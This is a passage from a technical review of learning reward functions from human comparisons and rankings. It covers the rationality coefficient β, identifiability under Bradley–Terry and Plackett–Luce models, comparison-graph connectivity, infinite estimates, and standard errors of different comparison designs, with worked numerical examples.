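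If the developer assumes β = 1, the answers favour the true reward function by 2.6 to 1, compared with only 1.14 to 1 at β = 0.1. At β = 10, the answers favour the false reward function by 4.4 to 1.

This happens because an answer that agrees with a reward function can at most double that function's likelihood relative to a coin flip, however high β is, while an answer that contradicts it can reduce the likelihood without limit. When the assumed β is very high, the answers that agree have almost no effect, and the fit favours the reward function with the smallest total gap across the answers that contradict it. That total is 1 for the true reward function and 0.8 for the false one. When the assumed β is very low, agreement and disagreement count equally, so the four correct answers outweigh the mistake. Lowering β further weakens the evidence without changing which reward function it favours.

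Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain the asymmetry:

- If a person never errs, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the developer assumes.
- A higher assumed β makes the learner more confident.
- If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

The explanation depends mainly on the proposition about mistakes, and the example agrees with it. When the true rewards differ by 1, the probability of the mistaken answer is 0.27 at β = 1, 0.007 at β = 5 and 0.00005 at β = 10.

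The proposition about people who never err is wrong as stated. Suppose the true weights on two features are 0.6 and 0.8, and a labeller correctly prefers an item that has one more unit of the first feature. At β = 1, the true weights give this answer a probability of 0.65, but weights of 1 and 0 give it 0.73, and both vectors have length 1. The published proof omits the denominator of Luce's rule. At any positive β, the true reward function does make an errorless person's choice at least as probable as any alternative in the set, and this weaker statement is still useful.

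The proposition about confidence holds only as a tendency, because its proof compares β = 0, where the learner keeps its prior, with the limit of infinite β, where it rules out every reward function that any answer contradicts. Confidence needn't rise steadily between these extremes. If every candidate agrees with an answer, the learner's belief is uniform at both extremes and uneven only at intermediate values of β.

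This is consistent with the claim that β only sets the units. In the five-question example, a developer who wrongly assumed β = 10 but let the rewards take any size could divide them all by 10, which would return the odds to 2.6 to 1 in favour of the true reward function. Ghosal and colleagues' candidates all have length 1, so the learner can't rescale them and can only account for mistakes by changing the relative values of the colours.

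Their advice to err on the low side therefore applies when something else fixes the scale, such as a bound, a prior or another source of feedback. With several sources, the danger is setting a noisy source's β too high relative to the others. A low value can also have drawbacks. In the penalty example, β = 0.5 lowered a win probability from 0.75 to 0.55.

Even in the grid, a low β gave less accurate tile values, although the agent behaved about as well. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to a constant added to every value, which they say can leave behaviour unchanged. But a longer path collects the constant more times before reaching the goal, so adding it can change which path is best. Shrinkage seems a likelier reason, because an unsure learner averages over many different vectors of tile values, which makes the result shorter. Multiplying every tile's value by the same positive number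 doesn't change which path is best.

### When people are biased as well as noisy

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Myopic people cared too little about later rewards. People with an "extremal" bias gave too much weight to the most intense moments. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists underestimated it. All of them chose with β = 1 according to their distorted values, so no β would describe them exactly.

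With demonstrations, calibrating β reduced regret for myopic and extremal people. For someone with both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the calibrated β, and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. Calibration also helped considerably with myopic comparisons, but only slightly with myopic decisions about when to stop the robot. With myopic demonstrations, a default β of 0.5 did nearly as well as calibration, and a default of 5 did worse than a default of 1.

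Calibration gave no improvement for optimism. The best-fitting β varied a lot between reward functions, so a value from the calibration tasks didn't suit the new task. Also, when optimism or pessimism was strong, no reward function in the set could reproduce the behaviour at any β. All the candidates fitted about equally badly, so the feedback could hardly distinguish between them, even after calibration.

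A good fit doesn't guarantee success. With extreme myopia, some reward functions matched the behaviour closely and the best β was stable across tasks, yet calibrating β still did worse than using the perfect model of the bias. Many different reward functions lead an extremely myopic person to behave in much the same way.

### The study with seven people

Seven people aged 21 to 58 then did the tasks in the grid. The screen showed them the value of each colour. For each of five reward functions, they gave five demonstrations and five comparisons. Demonstrating was difficult by design, because the agent took six steps per second and kept sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key. The comparisons had no time limit.

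Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β on four of the five reward functions and tested it on the fifth, for a total of 35 trials. Calibration reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but had no clear effect for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were nearly always right and a default β of 1 was too low. The benefit was largest when the learner could choose between the two types of feedback (p = 0.0001).

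The t-tests behind these p-values treat the 35 trials as independent, but each person contributed five, so the result for demonstrations is less secure than it looks. The conditions also favoured calibration, because people did the same task with the same interface throughout and always knew the exact reward.

The benefit may be larger in the last condition because a learner that chooses what to ask for uses β both to pick the question and to interpret the answer. In one simulation, Ghosal and colleagues gave people coefficients of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stopping the robot and 10 for comparisons. A learner that used a default of 1 for all three could not tell that comparisons were the best source, and the correct values helped most in choosing questions. In another simulation, the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stopping, and the default was 10.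 The learner still asked mostly for demonstrations, the most reliable source, but treated them as far more reliable than they were, so the correct values helped more in interpreting the answers.

Even when all feedback types had the same β, demonstrations weren't always the most informative. They were best when people were reliable, but comparisons were better when people were noisy. A demonstrator chooses from everything the agent could do, and a noisy one will often pick something that gives little information about the reward. A comparison can limit the choice to two informative options.

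### Letting β vary with the question

A person may be reliable on one topic and unreliable on another. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) therefore makes β depend on both the labeller and the pair of trajectories. Each of its four synthetic teachers is most reliable in one region of the task and less reliable further from it.

The experiments used two simulated robots, one that balances a pole on a cart and one that walks, and averaged the final rewards over five runs. Picking a teacher at random gave an average reward of 396 for the pole-balancing robot and 259 for the walker. Always asking the teacher with the highest β for each question gave 756 and 890. The pole-balancing rewards had standard deviations of over 300 in both conditions. The training loss doesn't contain β, so the improvement came entirely from asking better teachers, not from giving their answers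 more weight.

Some pairs combined trajectories from different regions, and no teacher was good at judging them. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such pairs by asking only about similar trajectories. This raised the walker's score to 950 but lowered the pole's to 580, possibly because the questions became uninformative. Combining similarity with disagreement among several reward models gave scores of 939 for the walker and 794 for the pole.

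Always choosing the most expert teacher isn't feasible with real people, because their β-functions are hidden. Those functions are hard to learn from the answers because, if β can take any positive value for each pair, the data determine only which item is better. A win rate of 73% could mean a gap of 1 with β = 1 or a gap of 10 with β = 0.1, and answers about other pairs don't show which is right. A developer needs either outside evidence of expertise or an assumption that β is the same across many questions, such as all the medical ones.

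### Letting β depend on the answer

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, get their outside evidence from a language model. It reads the prompt, both responses and the person's choice, then estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient for that comparison is

β = 1 / [1 + exp(−k·(θ − D))]

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of their two experiments θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a D of 0.3 gives β = 0.95 and a D of 0.5 gives β = 0.05. This is close to deleting every comparison that the judge considers biased.

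Horter and colleagues paired an unbiased answer with a biased one for questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring. The simulated labels favoured the biased answer three times out of four. In the larger experiment, models trained with a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or with random values, all chose the unbiased answer less than 2% of the time. The model trained with the judge's coefficients chose it 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training.

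Every fixed β fails, as expected, because changing a coefficient shared by all labels only rescales the fitted rewards. If a question has three biased labels and one unbiased label, the fitted reward gap favours the biased answer at every fixed β. With coefficients of 0.05 for the biased labels and 0.95 for the unbiased one, the gap is about 2.6 in favour of the unbiased answer.

A β that depends only on the question can't reverse a majority in this way. Horter and colleagues saw this on their smaller dataset, where scoring only the scenario gave 9.4% unbiased answers and scoring only the response gave 54.6%. But when β depends on the answer, the formula is no longer a probability model. At a gap of 2.6, it gives the unbiased choice a probability of 0.92 and the biased choice 0.47, which add up to 1.39. The method is better understood as weighting data according to a second opinion.

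The method can therefore only be as good as the judge's opinion. In the larger experiment, Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was systematically backwards. After this correction, it identified the more biased response in 82% of pairs. They also needed questions with known answers to choose θ and k. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, training with its coefficients raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one percentage point.

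All the labels in these experiments were artificial, and each question had an answer the researchers could call correct. With ordinary preferences, a judge that lowers β for choices it rates as irrational may be discounting the choices of people who want something else. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism.

### When a less reliable labeller is more useful

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that, even when the coefficients are known, asking the labeller with the highest β is often a mistake. If a is better than b, a labeller who sometimes errs will choose b more often when the gap in reward is small, so their mistakes are evidence of its size. A labeller who never errs will always choose a, so their choices don't show how large the gap is.

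Fisher information is a standard measure of how much one answer reveals about the reward gap between two items. Here it equals β²·p·(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better item. For a gap of 1, it is 0.20 at β = 1, rises to a maximum of 0.44 at β = 2.4, and falls to 0.17 at β = 5 and 0.005 at β = 10. The maximum always occurs where β times the gap is about 2.4, so the most informative labeller has a lower β when the gap is wider. At the maximum, the labeller chooses the better item about 92% of the time.

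Barnett and colleagues modelled the learner's belief about the reward gap between two items as a normal distribution. A higher β was more informative when this distribution was centred on zero or very wide, because the learner still had to find out which item was better. When the distribution was narrow and clearly on one side of zero, the learner was already fairly sure of the order, and a lower β was more informative.

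One experiment simulated restaurant recommendations, where the reward was a weighted sum of cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant was vegan-friendly. The 21 teachers had rationality coefficients (β) evenly spaced from 0 to 4. For each of 100 questions, the learner chose the teacher whose answer would reduce its expected error the most. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the weights more accurately this way than by always asking the most reliable teacher, choosing a teacher at random, or always asking the one with β = 1. The learner began with the more reliable teachers and moved to less reliable ones as it became more certain.

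Noise is useful only up to a limit. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which three professors with coefficients of 0, 0.01 and 50 compare types of research paper. In principle, the professor with β = 0.01 is sometimes more informative than the one with β = 50, but estimating a relevance gap to within one point would take about 40,000 answers from the noisier professor, and the simulations lasted 1,000 steps.

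Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, they prove that if a person's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero, an observer can learn which option is best but has no general guarantee of learning how much better it is. If the person instead settles into Boltzmann-rational choice, the observer can recover the values of all the options from how often the person picks each one.

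Both results assume that β is known, but a developer can estimate only the product of β and the reward gap from a labeller's mistakes. The developer therefore has to calibrate labellers, or compare them on shared questions, before deciding that an unreliable one is worth asking.

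## Finding out what sparse orderings can determine

Even with the right rationality coefficients, the judgements may leave some rewards undetermined. Preference data are usually sparse, a word that covers three separate problems:

- An order may contain few relations, so most items are unranked in it.
- The whole dataset may contain few links between items, so nobody compares some groups with others.
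- Labellers may judge each pair only once or twice.

A dataset can have one of these problems without the others. The three judgements a over b, b over c and c over a don't repeat any pair, but they have a unique best fit, with all three rewards equal. A thousand judgements of a over b have no best fit, because widening the gap between the two rewards always improves the fit.

### Factors that equal one

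Brown and colleagues note that when partial orders are sparse, many factors in the RRPO product equal one, so the code can ignore them. The product has one factor for each combination of an item and an order, so 1,000 fragments and 500 pairwise preferences give 500,000 factors. In each order only the preferred fragment has anything below it, so only 500 factors differ from one.

Skipping the rest saves computation but adds no information. Let a, b and c have rewards 2, 1 and 0 again, with β = 1, and suppose a labeller names a as the best of the three and leaves a fourth item, d, unranked. The gradient raises a's reward by 0.33 and lowers b's by 0.24 and c's by 0.09. Nothing is ranked below b or c, so they appear only in the denominator of a's factor, and this ordering can only lower their rewards. Item d appears in no denominator and gets no gradient.

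In a neural network, d's reward will still change, because the items share parameters, but the change is a guess based on other items. LEOPARD's smoothness penalty also applies to full trajectories that nobody has ranked. The penalty is lowest when the reward is constant along a trajectory, however good or bad the trajectory is, so it provides no evidence about quality.

### Groups that nobody has compared

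The comparison graph has a point for each item and a link between any two items that someone has ranked against each other. Suppose labellers rank a, b and c, and separately prefer d to e. The graph then has two disconnected groups. Changing the rewards of d and e from 1 and 0 to 101 and 100 leaves the likelihood the same, because every factor depends only on reward differences within a group. The judgements therefore provide no evidence about whether d is better than a.

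With k disconnected groups, a developer can add a different constant to the rewards in each group without affecting the fit. One of these constants only shifts the zero point of the whole scale, which is harmless. The other k − 1 are offsets between groups, which the rankings don't determine. Connecting the groups takes at least k − 1 further comparisons.

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, proves that once the zero point is fixed, the log-likelihood is strictly concave if and only if the comparison graph is connected. Strict concavity means there is at most one maximum, but doesn't guarantee that one exists. The result covers both Bradley–Terry comparisons and Plackett–Luce rankings.

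### When the best gap is infinite

Suppose a labeller compares a with b three times and always prefers a. If each item has its own adjustable reward and g is a's reward minus b's, the loss at β = 1 is 3·log[1 + exp(−g)]. The loss always falls as g grows, from 0.38 at g = 2 to 0.02 at 5 and 0.0001 at 10, so no finite gap minimises it. The best fit must also match each item's predicted number of wins to its actual number, and predicting three wins in three comparisons requires a win probability of 1, which only an infinite gap gives.

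A penalty on the squared gap keeps the estimated gap finite. With a penalty of 0.05g², the loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.4, which gives odds of 11 to 1. With 0.005g², the best gap is about 4.2 and the odds are 70 to 1. The judgements are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the penalty. If *a* had instead won 30 of 40 comparisons, the two penalties would give gaps of 1.08 and 1.10.

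Without a penalty, the fitted reward gap depends on when training stops. Starting from equal rewards with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent reaches a gap of about 4 after 100 steps, 6.4 after 1,000 and 8.7 after 10,000. Modelling 10% of human answers as coin flips, as Christiano and colleagues did, doesn't remove this dependence, because the likelihood still rises with the gap.

L. R. Ford gave the general condition for finite estimates in 1957, and Hunter extends it to Plackett–Luce rankings. For every item to have a finite estimate, there must be a chain of wins from each item to every other. In other words, for any split of the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. If one group had won every comparison between them, raising all its rewards together would keep improving the fit. The same argument applies to the RRPO loss, counting an item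 as beating everything below it in an order.

A chain of wins can return to its starting point only if some judgements conflict, and the judgements in a partial order never do. A single order therefore never gives finite rewards to separate items, even if it ranks every pair. When the reward has no other constraints, labellers' mistakes and disagreements keep the gaps finite.

This affects demonstrations in particular, because LEOPARD's encoding never ranks a positive demonstration below an agent trajectory. With separate rewards, the gap between them would therefore be infinite. Two unranked demonstrations would both have infinite rewards, and the order would provide no evidence about which was better.

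Real competitions can also fail the condition. Hunter fitted Plackett–Luce to the 2002 NASCAR season, which had 36 races and 87 drivers. Four drivers finished last in every race they entered, so they had no finite estimates, and Hunter removed them before fitting the other 83.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show how to find such cases before fitting. Their method draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison and works out which items can reach which others by following the arrows. Suppose the judgements are a over b, b over a, b over c and d over e. The pairs then fall into three classes:

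| Pair | Chains of wins | Fitted probability that the first item wins |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | Both directions | Between 0 and 1 (here 0.5) |
| a and c | Only from a to c | 1 |
| a and d | Neither direction | Anything from 0 to 1 |

A pair can be in the last class even if the graph is connected. For example, if a and b have each beaten c and there are no other judgements, no chain leads from a to b or from b to a.

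Fitting pairwise comparisons is a form of logistic regression. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the weights have no finite maximum-likelihood estimate when some set of weights never contradicts a judgement and strictly agrees with at least one. Statisticians call this separation, and a linear program can check for it. A model with a few features and thousands of noisy judgements usually avoids separation, because any weights that agree with some judgements contradict others.

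A large neural network may well be able to fit every label. Once it has ordered every training pair correctly, doubling all its outputs lowers the loss further, so no finite outputs minimize it. The size of the fitted rewards then depends on the regularization penalty and the stopping rule.

### Few judgements of each pair

Repeating a comparison shows how often people disagree about it, and the estimated gap in reward between the two options depends on that rate. With few repeats, the answers may all agree by chance. If the true gap is 1, three answers all agree 41% of the time, which makes the estimate infinite if there are no other comparisons. Ten answers all agree 4% of the time. But at a gap of 5, ten answers all agree 94% of the time, so repeating an easy comparison ten times seldom gives a finite estimate.

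Comparisons with other items can supply the missing chains without any repeats, but the resulting estimate may rest on very little. In Hunter's NASCAR fit, P. Jones finished fourth in his only race, while M. Martin's average place over 36 races was about twelfth. The fitted strengths give Jones odds of about 8 to 1 of beating Martin. The estimate exists and is unique, but few people would bet on it. (The size of such errors is a separate question from whether an estimate exists.)

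The value of repeated answers can also depend on who gives them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley–Terry model from annotators who each have fixed biases and always answer the same way. The randomness comes only from which annotator a developer asks. If this is right, asking one person the same question three times is no more informative than asking once, and the fitted gap measures disagreement within a population. If people instead vary from day to day, repeated answers from the same person are useful. A developer who records who gave each answer can check which description fits better.

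### What links one prompt to another

Language-model data are often sparse in all three ways. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley–Terry model, ranking chatbots and reward modelling. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had about 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in just one comparison, so N responses have only N/2 comparisons. But estimating N separate scores from random pairs requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N·log N.

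A dataset of 100,000 responses would therefore contain 50,000 separate pairs. If each response had its own reward, all 50,000 gaps would be infinite and 49,999 offsets between pairs would be free. More comparisons of the same pairs could make the gaps finite but would not connect one pair to another.

Reward modelling works because the model calculates rewards from features of the prompt and response, rather than fitting a separate reward for each response. These features are usually an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces. If many responses share features, comparisons of some are evidence about others. Sun and colleagues trace this idea to a 1973 model by Springall in which a competitor's strength is a weighted sum of known characteristics.

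Sharing features still doesn't determine every offset between prompts. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, the accuracy of the response and whether the prompt is medical. Two responses to the same prompt have the same value for the medical feature, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards. Its weight gets no gradient from the comparisons and stays at its initial value unless a penalty moves it. The accuracy weight gets a gradient, but using it to compare responses to different prompts assumes that accuracy is worth the same for both prompts.

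A neural network has the same problem, though it is harder to see. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that, in general, adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the Bradley–Terry loss, the pairwise accuracy and the ranking within each prompt unchanged. The share of the variation in reward that lies between prompts can therefore be anything from zero to almost all of it. A loss that fits numerical ratings, by contrast, penalises a reward whose average for a prompt differs from that prompt's average rating. When nobody has compared responses across prompts, only the shared network links the prompts.

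Whether the offset matters depends on how developers use the reward. If they use it to pick the best response to a given prompt, the offset cancels. It also doesn't affect which policy is best in reinforcement learning on single responses, since the policy doesn't choose its prompts. But the offset does matter if developers pick the best answers from a pool that covers many prompts, withhold answers below a fixed score, or use the average reward to judge whether a model handles medical questions worse than legal ones. Testing pairwise accuracy within prompts can't show that the reward is reliable for these uses.

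Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, and they argue for comparisons across prompts, which would supply the missing links between prompts. They also prove that a neural network's error in predicting preferences shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true reward is a smooth enough function of the embedding. This is a useful justification in principle, but the guaranteed rate is extremely slow for large embeddings. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/(s + d)) for n comparisons, where d is the number of embedding dimensions and s depends on smoothness and regularity. With s = 4 and d = 1,000, halving the bound would take about 10⁷⁵ times as much data. Actual errors may fall much faster, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. Accurate predictions within prompts also can't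 determine the reward offsets between prompts.

### What unlimited comparisons would determine

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which changes to a reward function would leave each kind of data unchanged. It covers environments with finitely many states, where each step has its own reward and later rewards may count for less.

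The paper's strongest result for comparisons is that if a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β compares every possible pair of trajectory fragments, the comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur, including its zero point. The zero point is identifiable because fragments can have different lengths. The person can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose reward is zero, so the log-odds of preferring the step are β times its reward.

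Real datasets rarely compare clips of different lengths. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change any prediction. This is harmless in the four tasks that Brown and colleagues used, because they fixed the length of every episode. But if an agent can end an episode early, a large enough constant makes it prefer to continue if the constant is positive and to stop if it is negative.

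Comparing only full trajectories from the starting states leaves more freedom in the reward function. Suppose an agent goes from the start to a halfway point and then to the goal, with rewards of 0 and 3 for the two steps. Rewards of 2 and 1 would give the same total. More generally, potential shaping assigns a number to each state, adds it to the reward for entering that state and subtracts it from the reward for leaving. (With discounting, the number added is first multiplied by the discount factor.) If every starting state has the same number, the difference between any two trajectories' totals stays the same, so comparing full trajectories cannot reveal the change. The rewards of steps that the agent can never reach are also free. Neither change affects which policies are optimal in the same environment, though the rewards of previously unreachable steps could matter in a new one.

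Comparisons determine less about the reward if the person never makes mistakes, because errorless choices show which trajectory is better but not by how much. They therefore can't determine even the reward's overall scale. In some environments, any change to the step rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero leaves every errorless comparison of fragments unchanged. Skalse and colleagues don't fully characterise what errorless comparisons of full trajectories determine, but they prove that these comparisons leave undetermined at least the overall scale and everything that Boltzmann-rational comparisons leave undetermined.

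The difference comes from the mistakes, since we can infer the size of the gap in reward between two trajectories from how often a Boltzmann-rational person picks the worse one. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the form of the noise and doesn't hold for many other kinds. For example, if a person picked the worse trajectory 10% of the time regardless of the gap, we couldn't infer its size from their mistakes.

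Order alone is enough to choose the best response from a fixed list. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same best response. But order is not enough when actions have uncertain results, because an agent must then weigh a chance of something very good against a chance of something bad. It is also not enough in the common form of RLHF that penalises a language model for departing from its original behaviour, because the size of the gap between rewards determines how far the model should depart.

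### How the assumed noise sets the gaps

Suppose that, over unlimited repeated comparisons, people prefer a to b 73% of the time and b to c 94% of the time. Three assumptions about the noise each fit both win rates exactly but imply different gaps in reward between the options. The last column gives the probability of getting a above which an agent should choose a gamble between a and c over a guaranteed b.

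| Assumed noise | Gap between a and b | Gap between b and c | Probability of a needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (Bradley–Terry) | 0.99 | 2.75 | 73% |
| Normal | 0.61 | 1.55 | 72% |
| Bradley–Terry, with 10% of answers random | 1.13 | 4.49 | 80% |

The rows use different units, so only the ratio of the two gaps is comparable between them. The gap between b and c is a little less than three times the gap between a and b under both the normal and Gumbel assumptions, but about four times if we allow for occasional careless answers. The choice of assumption matters more when the answers are more one-sided. Asking people to compare a with c would help, since the expected win rate is 95% if we allow for careless answers and about 98% under the other two assumptions, but telling these rates apart takes many answers, and a pair with only one answer has no measured win rate.

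Skalse and colleagues also consider a person who chooses without error between lotteries over trajectories. Those choices would fix the ratios between gaps without any assumption about noise, because they show which gambles the person accepts. But this approach assumes that people judge probabilities consistently.

The problem gets worse if the amount of noise can differ between responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that pairwise preferences can't determine both the rewards and the noise levels, since multiplying both by the same factor changes no prediction. Bradley–Terry avoids the problem by fixing the noise in advance. The paper instead adds information about how likely each response is to exceed two fixed thresholds.

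### Checks to run before fitting

1. Count the items that appear in no relation. Their rewards will come entirely from generalisation.
2. Find the connected groups in the comparison graph, and check whether any comparisons cross from one prompt to another. Where none do, the offsets depend on the model's features and training.
3. Draw an arrow for each win and find the groups in which every item can reach every other. Butler and Whelan's method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of items, but standard algorithms for strongly connected components find these groups in time proportional to the number of items plus arrows. For a reward model with shared features, check instead whether it could agree with every judgement.
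4. Choose the penalty and the stopping rule in advance, and plan a second fit with a penalty ten times smaller. Gaps that change a lot between the two fits depend mainly on the penalty.
5. Count the pairs that several different people have judged. If there are hardly any, the data can't show how often people disagree about the same pair.
6. Check whether all the clips have the same length. If they do, and the agent can end its episodes early, the developer needs some other way to set the zero point.
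7. Write down whether the reward only has to order responses to one prompt, or must also compare prompts or weigh gambles.

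## Estimating and reducing the error that sparse orderings leave

Reward estimates will be off even when the comparisons link every item and the answers conflict often enough for every estimate to be finite. This error arises because the same labellers could easily have given slightly different answers. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and it depends on the number of comparisons, the labellers' reliability and the choice of pairs.

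### How much one comparison reveals

Let g be the reward gap between a and b, and p the probability that a labeller prefers a. If the labeller does prefer a, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to g is β(1 − p). Otherwise it is −βp. At the true gap the slope averages zero, and its variance is

p·β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p)·β²p² = β²p(1 − p)

Fisher information from independent comparisons adds up, and the standard error of the estimated reward gap is about 1 divided by the square root of the total. With equal rewards and β = 1, the earlier formula gives 0.25 per comparison, so 25 comparisons contribute 6.25 and the standard error is about 0.40.

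Close pairs reveal the most about their own gap, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is 1/2. Reaching a standard error of 0.40 takes 25 comparisons at a gap of 0, 32 at a gap of 1, 60 at a gap of 2 and 940 at a gap of 5. At a gap of 5, people hardly ever make the mistakes that reveal its size. (Finding out which item is better is a different problem, and a wide gap makes it easier.)

For near-ties, each comparison provides information β²/4, so halving β, which makes the labeller noisier, quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The 25 comparisons needed at β = 1 become 100 at β = 0.5 and 2,500 at β = 0.1. A noisier labeller can still be the better choice when the gap is wide, as the results on choosing teachers showed.

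These standard errors are large-sample approximations, so they are unreliable when the gap is so wide that all 25 answers are likely to agree.

### Comparing designs with the same budget

A developer has four equally good items, a, b, c and d, and labellers with β = 1. The developer collects 25 comparisons each of a with b, b with c, and c with d. The estimated reward gap in each pair has a standard error of 0.40. The estimated gap between a and d is the sum of these three independent estimates, so its variance is 3 × 0.16 = 0.48 and its standard error is 0.69.

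The developer could instead spread the 75 comparisons over all six pairs, an average of 12.5 each. The direct comparisons of a with d then contribute 3.125 to the information. The routes through b and c each have two links, so each contributes half as much. The total is 6.25, so the standard error for a and d falls to 0.40.

| Design | Comparisons per link | Standard error for compared pairs | Largest standard error |
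|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 25 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Star (one item against each of the others) | 25 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Ring | 18.75 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Every pair | 12.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The third column is constant because, when the items are equally good, the squared standard error averaged over all the comparisons is 4k/(nβ²), where n is the number of comparisons and k is the number of free rewards (one fewer than the number of items). Here that is 4 × 3/75 = 0.16 for every design. Connecting the items better therefore doesn't reduce the average error across compared pairs, but it does reduce the error for pairs that a chain leaves far apart.

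The ranking of the designs can change when the rewards differ. If the true rewards are 6, 4, 2 and 0, the standard error of the estimated difference between the two ends is 1.07 with the chain and 1.24 with every pair, because half of the comparisons in the every-pair design go to pairs where the answer is nearly certain. But a developer must already know the order to lay out such a chain.

### Error rates for many items

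*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows how the error grows with the number of items. It assumes that the graph is connected, the rewards lie within a known range, the noise level is known (its σ is 1/β) and the developer fixes the pairs before seeing any answers. The results cover both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's normal model.

With d items and n comparisons, the best designs have a worst-case total squared error proportional to d²/n. The average squared error per item is proportional to d/n, so twice as many items need twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy. Comparing every pair achieves this rate, as do a star, which compares one item with each of the others, and an expander, a network with few links per item but no bottleneck.

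Chains, rings and barbells (two fully connected groups joined by a single link) do much worse, with a total error between d³/n and d⁴/n. All three have a bottleneck, which gives the graph's Laplacian (a matrix that records how often each pair is compared) a small second eigenvalue. Shah and colleagues conjecture a formula that would make d³/n the correct rate for all three.

The barbell resembles preference data from two prompts. Suppose labellers compare every pair among 50 responses to one prompt, every pair among 50 responses to another, and a single pair across the two. They judge each pair ten times, for 24,510 comparisons in total. If all the responses are equally good and β = 1, the standard error of an estimated reward difference is 0.13 within a prompt but 0.66 for most pairs across prompts. Moving 5% of the comparisons to the pair that links the prompts cuts the standard error for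 most cross-prompt pairs to 0.19 and leaves it at 0.13 within a prompt.

Comparing every pair is impractical for large collections, since 1,000 items make 499,500 pairs. Shah and colleagues recommend an expander graph when comparisons are scarce. Pairs chosen at random are very likely to form one once each of the d items has more than about log d links on average, or about seven for 1,000 items.

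The rates are more useful for comparing designs than for deciding how many labels to buy. At β = 1, the upper bound contains a factor of about 23 if every reward is within 1 of the average, but about 120 million if the rewards are within 5. In simulations with the narrower range, the error was at most about 9d²/n for the good designs.

Shah and colleagues also tried five designs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 140 workers for each of three tasks: judging the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. Comparing every pair generally gave the smallest errors, and the chain gave the largest.

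The star's good rate depends heavily on the choice formula. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that without one, a connected graph may not be enough even with unlimited answers. For instance, if labellers make mistakes equally often however large the gap between two items, comparing each item with the centre of a star shows only whether that item is better or worse than the centre, which leaves no way to rank two items that both beat it. A design that compares many different pairs directly is safer if the formula is in doubt.

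### What a longer ranking is worth

Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, extended the theory to people who each rank a subset of the items. They assume that labellers follow the Plackett–Luce model and that rewards lie in a fixed range. If each appearance of an item in a person's ranking counts as one placement, reliable estimates for n items need a number of placements at least proportional to n. A constant multiple of n·log n placements is enough if each person ranks a random subset.

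They also derive a limit on the accuracy of any unbiased estimate. When all items are equally good, a ranking of k items contains as much information as 2(k − H) pairwise comparisons, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k.

| Items in the ranking | Equivalent number of comparisons | Responses read per equivalent comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 8.8 | 0.8 |

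Longer rankings reduce how much labellers read, but not necessarily how many decisions they make. A labeller who sorts seven responses by comparing two at a time may need 13 or more comparisons to produce information worth 8.8 comparisons. Ranking therefore looks more attractive for long responses, where reading takes most of the time, than for clips that last a second or two.

Most of the information comes from the full order. Picking only the best of seven is worth just 1.7 comparisons.

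The reduction in reading is limited too. However long the ranking, the last column can't fall below 0.5, a quarter of its value for pairs. Hajek and colleagues found a similar difference in simulations with 1,024 items. They generated full rankings and then cut them into pieces, keeping the number of placements the same. Cutting them into pairs made the squared error about four times as large when the items were equally good, and about six times as large when the rewards ranged from −2 to 2.

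### Reward models with shared features

So far each item has had its own reward. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of d known features, as in the simplest language-model case, the developer has to estimate only d weights.

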